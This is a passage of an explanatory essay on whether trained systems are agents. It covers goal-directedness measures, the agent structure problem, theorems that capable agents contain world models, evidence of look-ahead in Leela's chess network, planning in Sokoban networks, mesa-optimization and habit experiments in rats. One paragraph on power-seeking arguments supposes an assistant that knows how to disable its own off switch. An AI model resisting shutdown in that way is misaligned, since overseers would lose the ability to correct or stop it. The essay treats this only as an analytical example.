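They mainly conclude that a score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system. The inventors of these measures would mostly agree, since they took the idea from Dennett. But two people who agree on a utility function, a set of variables and a range of situations will calculate the same score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly replies that the measure makes an interpretation explicit and relative to particular candidate goals. It concedes that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective is the system's own. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), mathematicians still need to define "goal" precisely enough to settle such questions.

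Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without defining the goal. Simulations would widen the range of situations tested, but an observer would still have to say what a system is persisting in to decide whether it is persisting.

The most damaging objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may or may not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. It might even be looking for something yellow, with no idea that it's cheese. A theorem in MacDermott and colleagues' paper makes part of this problem precise. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its measured goal-directedness must be at least as high for getting cheese as for ending hunger. The measure therefore can't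 show that the mouse wants the cheese only as a means to an end.

If we test a mouse only with yellow cheese, and nothing else in the tests is yellow, it will get the same score for the goal "cheese" as for the goal "something yellow". We would have to offer it yellow wax or white cheese to find out which goal predicts what it does next.

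## What competent behaviour implies about internal structure

A mouse that looks up its moves in a table can behave exactly like one that plans, but something had to fill in the table. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant made a general conjecture along these lines. If a program behaves like an agent, he suggested, there is agent-like architecture in at least one of three places:

- the program itself
- the program's causal history
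- the process that brought the program to our attention

A system has an agent-like architecture, under one definition he offered, if it has a world model and a goal and searches possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

### Where a lookup table gets its moves

With a table like the one in Block's conversation machine, the architecture may be in the history, because the programmers worked out the entries.

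When nobody planned a table, it matters how the table came to our attention. Suppose a maze has 30 junctions with two ways to turn at each, and a simple program prints all 2³⁰ possible tables of turns, about a billion. One of them takes the mouse straight to the cheese. The printing program has no goal and no model of the maze, but anyone who wants to show us the good table has to find it, either by testing tables or by working out the route. Someone could also pick the right table by luck, so Garrabrant thought the conjecture might have to be about probabilities.

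Garrabrant didn't think he had stated the question precisely. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the conjecture true but uninformative. The discussion of his post also turned to the *Sphex* wasp. The wasp evolved through selection among many variations on its ancestors, so perhaps it is part of a larger agent that did the searching. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution.

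If evolution counts, training a neural network presumably does too, since training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Every trained network would then satisfy the conjecture through its history, whether or not the network itself plans. This makes the conjecture easier to believe but much less useful for prediction. If somebody blocks a corridor after the table is finished, the planner who wrote it can't help the mouse unless the planner allowed for that blockage in advance.

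### The agent structure problem

Later researchers have mostly asked whether the architecture is in the system itself. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) asked this about systems that steer distant parts of the world, and offered a bounty for progress. Alex Altair and colleagues (2024) tried to formalize the question mathematically in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Their working definition of agent structure consists of a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of what the system values.

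They imagine running every possible policy in a large class of environments and discarding the ones that do badly. The environments have to be varied, or a simple rule might do well in all of them. Their example is our mouse's rule of following the left wall, which solves every maze that has no loops.

Lookup tables would pass this first filter, so Altair and colleagues suggest two more. One is to limit the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With four possible observations at each step, that is about a million rows for sequences of ten steps and about a trillion for twenty, whereas a planning program can stay the same length. The other is to add new environments, for which a finite table may have no rows.

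The hope is that the surviving policies become more agent-like as they run for longer, perform better and have shorter descriptions. Ideally, you could calculate the minimum amount of agent structure a trained model must contain from its size, how long it ran and how well it did.

A bundle of heuristics is harder to filter out than a table, because the mouse with 300 rules has a much shorter description than a table of its moves and can handle many mazes nobody has tried. Altair and colleagues expect agents to outperform heuristics over long runs, but they haven't proved it, and they allow that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. They say their idea isn't yet even a conjecture, because they haven't defined most of the terms, including the degree of agent structure.

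*Agent structure problem*, from Dovetail, the research group that formed around this work, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". In March 2026, LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* still described it as an open question. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a February 2026 talk by Winter Cross titled "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", but having some structure is a weaker property than being structured like an agent.

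Dovetail argues that finding out whether reliable performance across many environments implies agent structure would help with AI safety, whatever the answer. If it mostly does, we could put a lower limit on how agentic a system is by watching it perform. If it doesn't, some systems can perform reliably without agent structure, and Dovetail concludes that these would be less dangerous. That conclusion needs further argument, because a bundle of heuristics can also be dangerous.

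### Reading a world model from a mouse's choices

Researchers have made more progress on one part of agent structure, the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned the information that a world model would contain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a world model, because a machine can keep checking the world itself.

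The environment has a finite number of states. Each action the agent takes in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The agent's policy takes in a goal as well as the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Two numbers describe how competent the agent is:

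- The goal depth n is the largest number of subgoals in any sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate d limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 60% and d = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Now suppose a door opens on 60% of pushes, and we want to discover that number from the mouse's choices alone. We give the mouse an either-or goal. It must press a red or a blue button, then push the door five times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The mouse can't change how often the door opens, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely result.

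| k | Chance of success after red (at most k) | Chance of success after blue (more than k) | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | Blue |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | Blue |
| 2 | 32% | 68% | Blue |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | Red |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | Red |

We ask for the mouse's first move at each value of k. A perfect mouse switches from blue to red at k = 3, so we estimate that the door opens on 3/5 of pushes, or 60%. We were lucky to get the exact answer, because the mouse would make the same five choices for any door that opens between 50% and 69% of the time. With more pushes, the range gets narrower.

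An imperfect mouse may press the wrong button when the two chances are nearly equal. But at k = 2, pressing red would give it less than half the best possible chance of success, which a failure rate of 0.1 doesn't allow. So its choices still contain a good deal of information about the door.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the recovered estimate is at most:

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

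Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so five pushes give a depth of 11 and fifty give a depth of 101. For a door that opens half the time and a mouse with a failure rate of 0.1:

- At n = 11, the error is at most √(0.5 / 9) = 0.24.
- At n = 101, it is at most √(0.5 / 90) = 0.07.

In the first case, our estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. In the second, it must be between 0.43 and 0.57.

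An agent that usually fails can still have an accurate model if it does well enough at very long tasks. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 1,001, the limit on the error is again 0.07. For a rare event, though, the error can be larger than the event's probability. If the door has a 1% chance of triggering a trap, then at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error could be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the mouse might not have learned that the trap exists.

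Richens and colleagues also tried to recover models from simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Even so, the method worked fairly well. With goals up to depth 50, its average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. But the researchers had built the agents to plan with a learned model. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

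### Agents that want only the next thing

The theorem applies only to agents that pursue goals over more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough model of the environment from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, however good it is at getting them.

Suppose the mouse wants the door to open on the next push, and can push with its nose or its paw. It only needs to know which works better. If both work equally well, using the paw is a perfect choice whether the door always opens or never does, so we can't infer the probability of the door opening from that choice. The proof generalizes this example. Any choices a short-sighted agent makes would be perfect in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

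The theorem also requires many goals. A mouse that only wants cheese, and always turns the same way at a given junction, makes ten left-or-right choices in a maze with ten junctions. Those choices fit in ten bits, which is far too few to record how often each door jams. The three-rule mouse can't take instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem applies more naturally to an assistant that people ask to do many different things.

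### Coin tosses and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

Randomness makes the agent's choices less informative. The red and blue options together cover every possible result, so a mouse that knows nothing about the door can choose a button by tossing a coin and succeed half the time. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below 0.5, and his limit on the error is looser. For the door that opens half the time, with d = 0.1 and fifty pushes, the limit is 0.12 instead of 0.07. For agents that don't act at random, he also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between seeing the door open several times in a row and seeing it stay shut several times in a row.

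The result for hidden states is stranger, because even a blind mouse must have the information. It has to press the right button before it wanders around pushing things. With no time limit, it eventually finds the door as often as it needs to, and it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and points out that the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the blind mouse could see, it would need to know nothing. He also suspects that the result might fail if agents had to finish quickly.

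In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so that we can recreate a situation and test the agent in it repeatedly. They conclude that an agent that is optimal for enough goals must have a model that predicts what it will observe.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average when betting on future observations. One of his theorems is about memory. Suppose two junctions look identical, but the cheese is on the left 75% of the time if the mouse has just passed a red door and 25% of the time if it has passed a blue one. A mouse that forgets the colour will be right half the time on average instead of the possible three-quarters, a shortfall of one third. Any mouse with a smaller shortfall must remember something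 about the colour.

Nayebi also proves a result he calls "informational modularity". If tasks fall into separate groups, such as finding food and avoiding cats, a competent agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each group. The memory doesn't need a separate part for each group, because a single tangled memory that preserved all the distinctions would also satisfy the result. The agent also doesn't need to remember anything that the tests never require.

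### Information without a planner

A mouse could pass the five-push test with five separate rules, one for each value of k: press blue for 0, blue for 1, blue for 2, red for 3 and red for 4. None of these rules includes a probability, and no part of the mouse stores the number 0.6. Yet we could recover the same estimate from its choices as from a planner's.

A bundle of heuristics that achieved enough different goals at enough depth would meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, and so would a huge table that listed a good move for every goal and history. They say they proved that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they mention that people generalize through quick heuristics as well as deliberate reasoning. The theorem is therefore compatible with part of Brooks's view, since he objected to explicit representations, and the policy's information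 about the world need not be explicit.

We can also recover a model from an agent that can't use the model itself. We found the door's probability by comparing answers to several questions. The mouse with five rules has no way of making that comparison, so it couldn't work out how many pushes it would need, on average, to open the door ten times, whereas a planner with an explicit model could.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a stable goal. It assumes that somebody supplies a goal each time, so the agent may have no lasting aim of its own, like a taxi driver who goes wherever the passengers ask. And it covers new goals in a familiar environment, so we can't infer from it what the agent would do if the environment changed.

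These results weaken one reason for thinking that heuristics make a system less like an agent, which is that a bundle of shortcuts contains no information about the consequences of its actions. That may be true of a mouse with three rules, but a system that achieves many long and varied goals must contain such information. Belrose and Pope's objection that an all-purpose network would carry useless information is also weaker when the task is to do almost anything a user asks, because most information about consequences will be useful for some request. The results mostly don't affect their doubts about a separate goal slot or about extending goals to new situations.

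People who expect advanced AI to seek power can use the theorem to support one of their premises, that a very capable system will have information about how its actions affect the world. They still need separate evidence for their other premises, such as that the system will have lasting aims. An assistant might contain the information needed to disable its own off switch and never do so, because nobody has given it a goal that disabling the switch would serve.

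## Search guided by heuristics in chess and Sokoban networks

A system can contain a lot of information about the results of its actions without using it to plan, so researchers have to study how a network works inside to find out whether it plans. Some of their most detailed findings come from networks that play chess, where programmers have decades of experience with search, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

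### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the chess program AlphaZero. Its search relies on learned heuristics, which determine which moves it examines and how it scores them.

The shortcuts come from a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which is a first guess about which moves are worth examining. The other is a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network produces both in a single pass, without trying out any moves.

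The search then simulates sequences of moves. Each sequence, called a "visit", starts from the current position and continues until it reaches a position the program hasn't evaluated yet. The network gives that position a value, and the program uses it to update the average value of every move along the way.

At each step of a visit, the program follows the move with the highest score. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero, gives the formula:

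score = Q + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the average value the program has found so far for positions after the move, and AlphaZero sets it to 0 for a move it hasn't visited. P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

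Suppose c is 1 and there are only two legal moves. The network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.8, and the positions after it are worth 0.3. It gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 0.2, but the positions after that are worth 0.9. The first visit evaluates the current position, and the next eight all go to the quiet move. Then the scores change places:

| Visits so far | Score of the quiet move | Score of the sacrifice | Next visit |
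|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 + 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.70 | 0 + 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.40 | Quiet move |
| 9 | 0.3 + 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.57 | 0 + 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.60 | Sacrifice |
| 10 | 0.3 + 0.8 × 3.16/9 = 0.58 | 0.9 + 0.2 × 3.16/2 = 1.22 | Sacrifice |

After 18 visits, the search has visited the sacrifice nine times and the quiet move eight times, so the program would sacrifice its queen. If it had stopped after nine visits, it would have played the quiet move. If the sacrifice had been worth −0.5, its score would have dropped to −0.18 after one visit, and the search would have gone back to the quiet move.

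The search can therefore correct the network's first guess, but a bad enough guess can delay the correction for a long time. If the network had given the sacrifice a probability of 0.01 and the quiet move 0.99, the program would not have looked at the sacrifice until after about 1,090 visits. A search can inherit its network's blind spots in this way, as some very strong Go programs have.

A chess program with good heuristics can play well while examining far fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, yet it won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. Stockfish also used heuristics, though less selective ones. It scored positions with handwritten terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety, and it used rules of thumb to skip lines that looked hopeless.

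AlphaZero learns its heuristics from the searches it runs while playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its probability for each move matches the share of visits the move received in the search, and its values match the results of the games. Moves that the program once needed a search to find therefore become part of its first guess in later games. In the example, nine of the 17 visits to the two moves went to the sacrifice, so training would push the network's probability for it up from 20% towards 53%.

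So the network has either learned a huge number of patterns that tend to go with good moves, or learned to do some of the looking ahead itself.

### Looking ahead without a search tree

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design. They removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. The network runs only once per position, but it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

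In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. A network that looked ahead would need some representation of the rook on h4 before choosing the knight move.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a smaller, weaker version does not, since simple heuristics may be enough for the puzzles both can solve. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square at each of its 15 layers, so they could test whether the numbers for h4 matter while h4 is still empty.

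For the first test, they made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra piece, chosen to alter the network's move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered position into the original one. In a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, copying the numbers for the third move's destination was enough, on average, to cut a 50% chance of playing the right move to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, copying the numbers for any other square would have cut it to 37% at most.

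The second test was on attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Cutting that one connection did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was enough to lower a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less.

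Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. The researchers took puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move and blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information from that move's destination square. The damage was at least as large in 60% of these puzzles. These heads seem to help the network work out what the piece would do after reaching that square.

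For the third test, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small program meant to read one piece of information from a network's internal numbers. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random settings, so it was not simply computing the move itself.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the other two tests are more important. They show that interfering with information about the third move changes the network's choice of the first. But the researchers chose hard puzzles, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, so the results are evidence of look-ahead but not of search, which requires comparing at least two lines.

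In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for longer lines and for comparisons. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, but the evidence weakened with distance. A probe could read the seventh move's destination from the trained network only slightly better than from an untrained one.

To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is what we would expect if the network was comparing the lines by where they led.

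The network seems to make these comparisons using heuristics that are active in some contexts and not in others. The head that carries information from h4 to g6 matters most when the line ends in checkmate and when the opponent captures on the square where a piece has just landed. In longer lines without checkmate, a different head matters more. But the first head seems to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it comes at moves one to three or moves three to five, so the network can use the same specialized head at several points in a line. Cruz couldn't say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

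### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same chess network often does not play a winning move that it has found by looking ahead.

Researchers worked out which move the chess network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. These interim choices make some sense as chess. In one puzzle, they were greedy captures in the early layers, a check after the tenth and a patient rook move after the thirteenth, while the final output was the correct knight sacrifice. The choices also get stronger in later layers. In a tournament between versions of the network stopped at different layers, the ratings were 993 after the sixth layer, 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the fifteenth and last.

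In many other puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the earlier study's difficulty filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle only if the network, given the first move of the winning line, assigned a probability above 50% to each of its own later moves in that line.

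With 15 layers to choose from, one of them might hit on the right move by luck. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, and look-ahead seemed to be working normally there too:

- The third move's destination was again unusually important.
- Cutting the single connection from the third move's destination to the first's again had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
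- A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Interference had somewhat smaller effects in the forgotten puzzles than in the solved ones, but the right move started with a lower probability, which left less room for it to fall. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer. This would be odd if the middle layers had found the move only by chance.

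The moves that disappeared had something in common. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, while the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that learned preferences for safe play were pushing the sacrifices out. To check, they used some of Stockfish's handwritten scoring terms, such as king safety, and calculated for each layer:

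preference for king safety = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move) × (change in king safety)

If a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 40, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. The early and middle layers mostly favoured attacking moves. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

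The researchers then steered the network by shifting its internal numbers after the fourteenth layer, in the direction that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

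The same shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it can't have worked only by uncovering solutions the network had already found. Aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whatever the reason for its earlier failures. Sandmann and colleagues also don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety. Still, together with the look-ahead tests, the steering is good evidence that this preference often keeps the network from playing moves that look-ahead supports.

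### A conflict between useful parts

The network was trained to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether it also favored the safe move. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move. Training would therefore have rewarded the sacrifices if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. A habit that worked well in ordinary games seems to have carried over to rare positions where it does harm.

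The habit may be worth having overall. Although the last layer drops many solutions, it raises the network's rating by about 600 points, so removing it to recover the sacrifices would make the network a much weaker player.

In the forgotten puzzles, the network lacks unity of purpose, since a later part undoes the work of an earlier one. Its choice of move also conflicts with its estimate of the chance of winning. When shown the positions after the right move and after its own choice, it gave the first a better chance of winning in 97.0% of cases. Yet its failures follow a pattern of caution. The description "it plays to win" predicts most of its moves, and adding "but avoids sacrifices" predicts its mistakes as well. Discovering that the network looks ahead would not have been enough to work out that it avoids sacrifices.

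The conflict can also disappear when the network is part of a larger system. With external search, Leela finds the forgotten solutions if it has enough time, just as the search in the two-move example eventually turned to the sacrifice. The last layer slows this search by giving the right move a low starting probability, though it speeds up the search in puzzles the network already solves. So the network on its own can be a poor guide to how coherent the whole engine is.

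### A Sokoban plan made of local rules

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, so its ability to look ahead may be less surprising than the same ability in a network trained by trial and error. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained that way. It learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game.

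The network controls an agent that can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Bush and colleagues would count the network as a planner only if they had evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. These conditions don't require a separate world model.

Researchers trained probes on a Sokoban network to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a direct route turned out to be impossible, the arrows often shifted to a longer one. The network also made plans in levels with more boxes and targets than it had met in training, and changed its plans when walls appeared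 or disappeared.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's internal numbers to mark the squares of the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. At the most responsive layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time when the change targeted its own path and 80.6% when it targeted a box's path. Random changes at that layer succeeded only 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

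Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps before its first move gave the network time to improve its plan. The ability to benefit from extra time appeared during training together with the plans, which fits the idea that the network was using that time to plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 "channels", each a grid with one number for each square of the board. The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels, which hold the planned routes. A high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the network will push it to the right.

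The network changes these numbers by means of kernels, small local rules that apply in the same way all over the board. In simplified form, they build a plan like this:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets. They mark the first push of a possible route beside a box and the last push beside a target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen the route. If it has a push to the right on one square, they add another on the next square along. Separate kernels do the same backwards from the target. The kernels for turning are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
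3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop the route from growing through them.
4. The extension kernels spread negative numbers as well as positive ones, so a blockage at one end of a route can erase the steps that lead to it.
5. When two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's number until the stronger one wins.

If a box is on the first of seven squares in a row and its target is the seventh, the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network starts by marking squares 1 and 6. If each round extends the route by one square from each end, the first round adds squares 2 and 5, and the second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Working only from the box would have taken five rounds.

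If there is a wall on square 4, a push to the right from square 3 is impossible, so square 3 gets a negative number, which spreads back to squares 2 and 1 over the next rounds. On square 1, "push down" may then score higher than "push right", and a route around the wall can start to grow. Each kernel only combines numbers from nearby squares, and none contains a complete route, but together they generate routes, eliminate the ones that don't work and select among the rest.

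Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network depends on the path channels by erasing what those channels had stored from one step to the next. The channels could still respond to the current board but could no longer keep a plan. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the researchers did the same to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter much more. The other channels hold mostly short-term information, some of which the network uses in simpler rules for picking its next move.

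Training penalised the agent slightly for every step, and the network prefers short routes, but its path channels don't record the length of each plan. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, which gives it time to suppress the alternatives. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Assuming that the agent wants to finish in as few steps as possible would have predicted its behaviour well in ordinary levels but failed in that one.

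The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and very long routes tended to be unstable. When the researchers made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 by 40 level. The same procedure worked on the larger board, but training had set its strength for shorter routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks from separate training runs. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in one that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Sokoban and Pac-Man both take place on grids, which suit local rules like these particularly well, so these results don't establish whether networks learn to plan in environments that suit such rules less well. Researchers have also looked for planning in language models.

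### Whether search and heuristics are alternatives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimization" for cases in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network proves that there are mesa-optimizers that act as agents. They argue that the numbers in its path channels work much like scores for possible moves.

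The network certainly fits the intent of the definition, but it is less clear whether it fits the exact wording, because it never scores complete plans against each other, and its tendency to take short routes comes from the timing of its calculation, not from an explicit objective.

The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. A control process has only one path through the world and must steer along it as well as it can. His main example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile. Thermostats and plants are also controllers, and neither needs to search through options.

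Demski later applied the contrast to trained networks. Mesa-search is a search that a network has learned to run internally. In mesa-control, a network steers towards some outcome without necessarily searching, perhaps using simple heuristics. Demski thought a mesa-controller that keeps learning while people use it could still adapt to new situations and do clever things, so the fact that it doesn't plan strategically using a model of the world didn't make it seem much safer to him.

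A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* asked whether the distinction between search and control means much. Whole systems are hard to classify this way because one kind of process can contain the other. Demski points out that a chess program is a controller, since it can't take back its moves, but it uses search to choose them. The search also contains a controller, because examining each position takes time and the program has to choose which to examine next. In AlphaZero, the network's heuristics largely determine that choice. In Leela, the heuristics that guide the search contain look-ahead, which in turn contains narrow, context-dependent heads.

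A network can therefore be made of heuristics that together carry out a search. As with the arithmetic neurons, narrow rules can add up to a general procedure, in this case planning. But finding a planning procedure doesn't show that the plan will determine what the network does, as the forgotten chess puzzles make clear. It also doesn't show that the network has goals beyond the game.

The distinction still helps predict particular decisions. The three-rule mouse discovers that a corridor is a dead end by walking into it, so waiting at the junction first doesn't help. The Sokoban network can abandon a blocked route before the agent has pushed any boxes, and its plans improve if it waits. This difference matters more in Sokoban, where a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, than in mazes where the mouse can always back out and loses only time.

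## How rats, ant colonies and committees combine mixed parts

Researchers could test whether the Sokoban network plans by changing the numbers inside it. Psychologists can test something similar in a rat without intervening in its brain, and they have concluded that the same rat may act with a result in mind at one stage of training and from habit at another.

### A rat, a lever and spoiled food

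A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. It may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. Or it may press out of habit, because the lever triggers pressing whatever the result. While the rat is hungry and the food keeps coming, we can't tell which by watching.

In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them with a test called outcome devaluation:

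1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
2. The experimenters make the food unattractive, either by pairing it with poison or by letting the rat eat its fill of it.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now delivers nothing. The experimenters count the presses and compare them with presses for a food they haven't devalued.

Step 3 must omit the food because if each press delivered the spoiled food, even a rat acting only from habit would gradually learn to stop. When no food is delivered, a rat that presses less must have combined two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having.

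Adams found that after the poisoning, rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with very long training did not. Later experiments repeated the result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment, with food worth 1 during training and −1 after the poisoning. A goal-directed process calculates the value of pressing from its expected result, so the value drops from 1 to −1 at once. A habit has only a stored score for pressing, which stays near 1 until the rat presses and something bad happens. Looking up a stored score is faster than working out consequences, and after long training in an unchanging cage it is nearly as accurate.

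Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Before a three-minute test, each rat spent an hour eating either ordinary chow or the food it had worked for, to devalue that food. Devaluation reduced pressing after 8 days of training but not after 16, as expected. It also failed to reduce pressing after 2 days, when the rats had had little time to form a habit. A rat that fails the test may be acting from habit, or it may not yet have learned what its action produces, so failing is weaker evidence of habit than passing is of goal pursuit.

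Cues also influence habits. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage. The 13 rats passed the devaluation test after one session but became insensitive to devaluation within six. According to *Stimulus control of habits*, habits can be specific to the signal present during training, which makes them heuristics that work only in certain contexts.

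Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of control depend on different mechanisms. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025) reports that inducing inflammation in one small region of the rat's brain shifted the balance towards goal pursuit.

The effect of long training is much less certain in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation by overtraining them had all failed. People do have habits, so perhaps a few days in a laboratory aren't enough to create one, or volunteers think harder about a strange task than about a familiar one like making coffee. In either case, the rat result is not a safe basis for a general law about what training does to minds.

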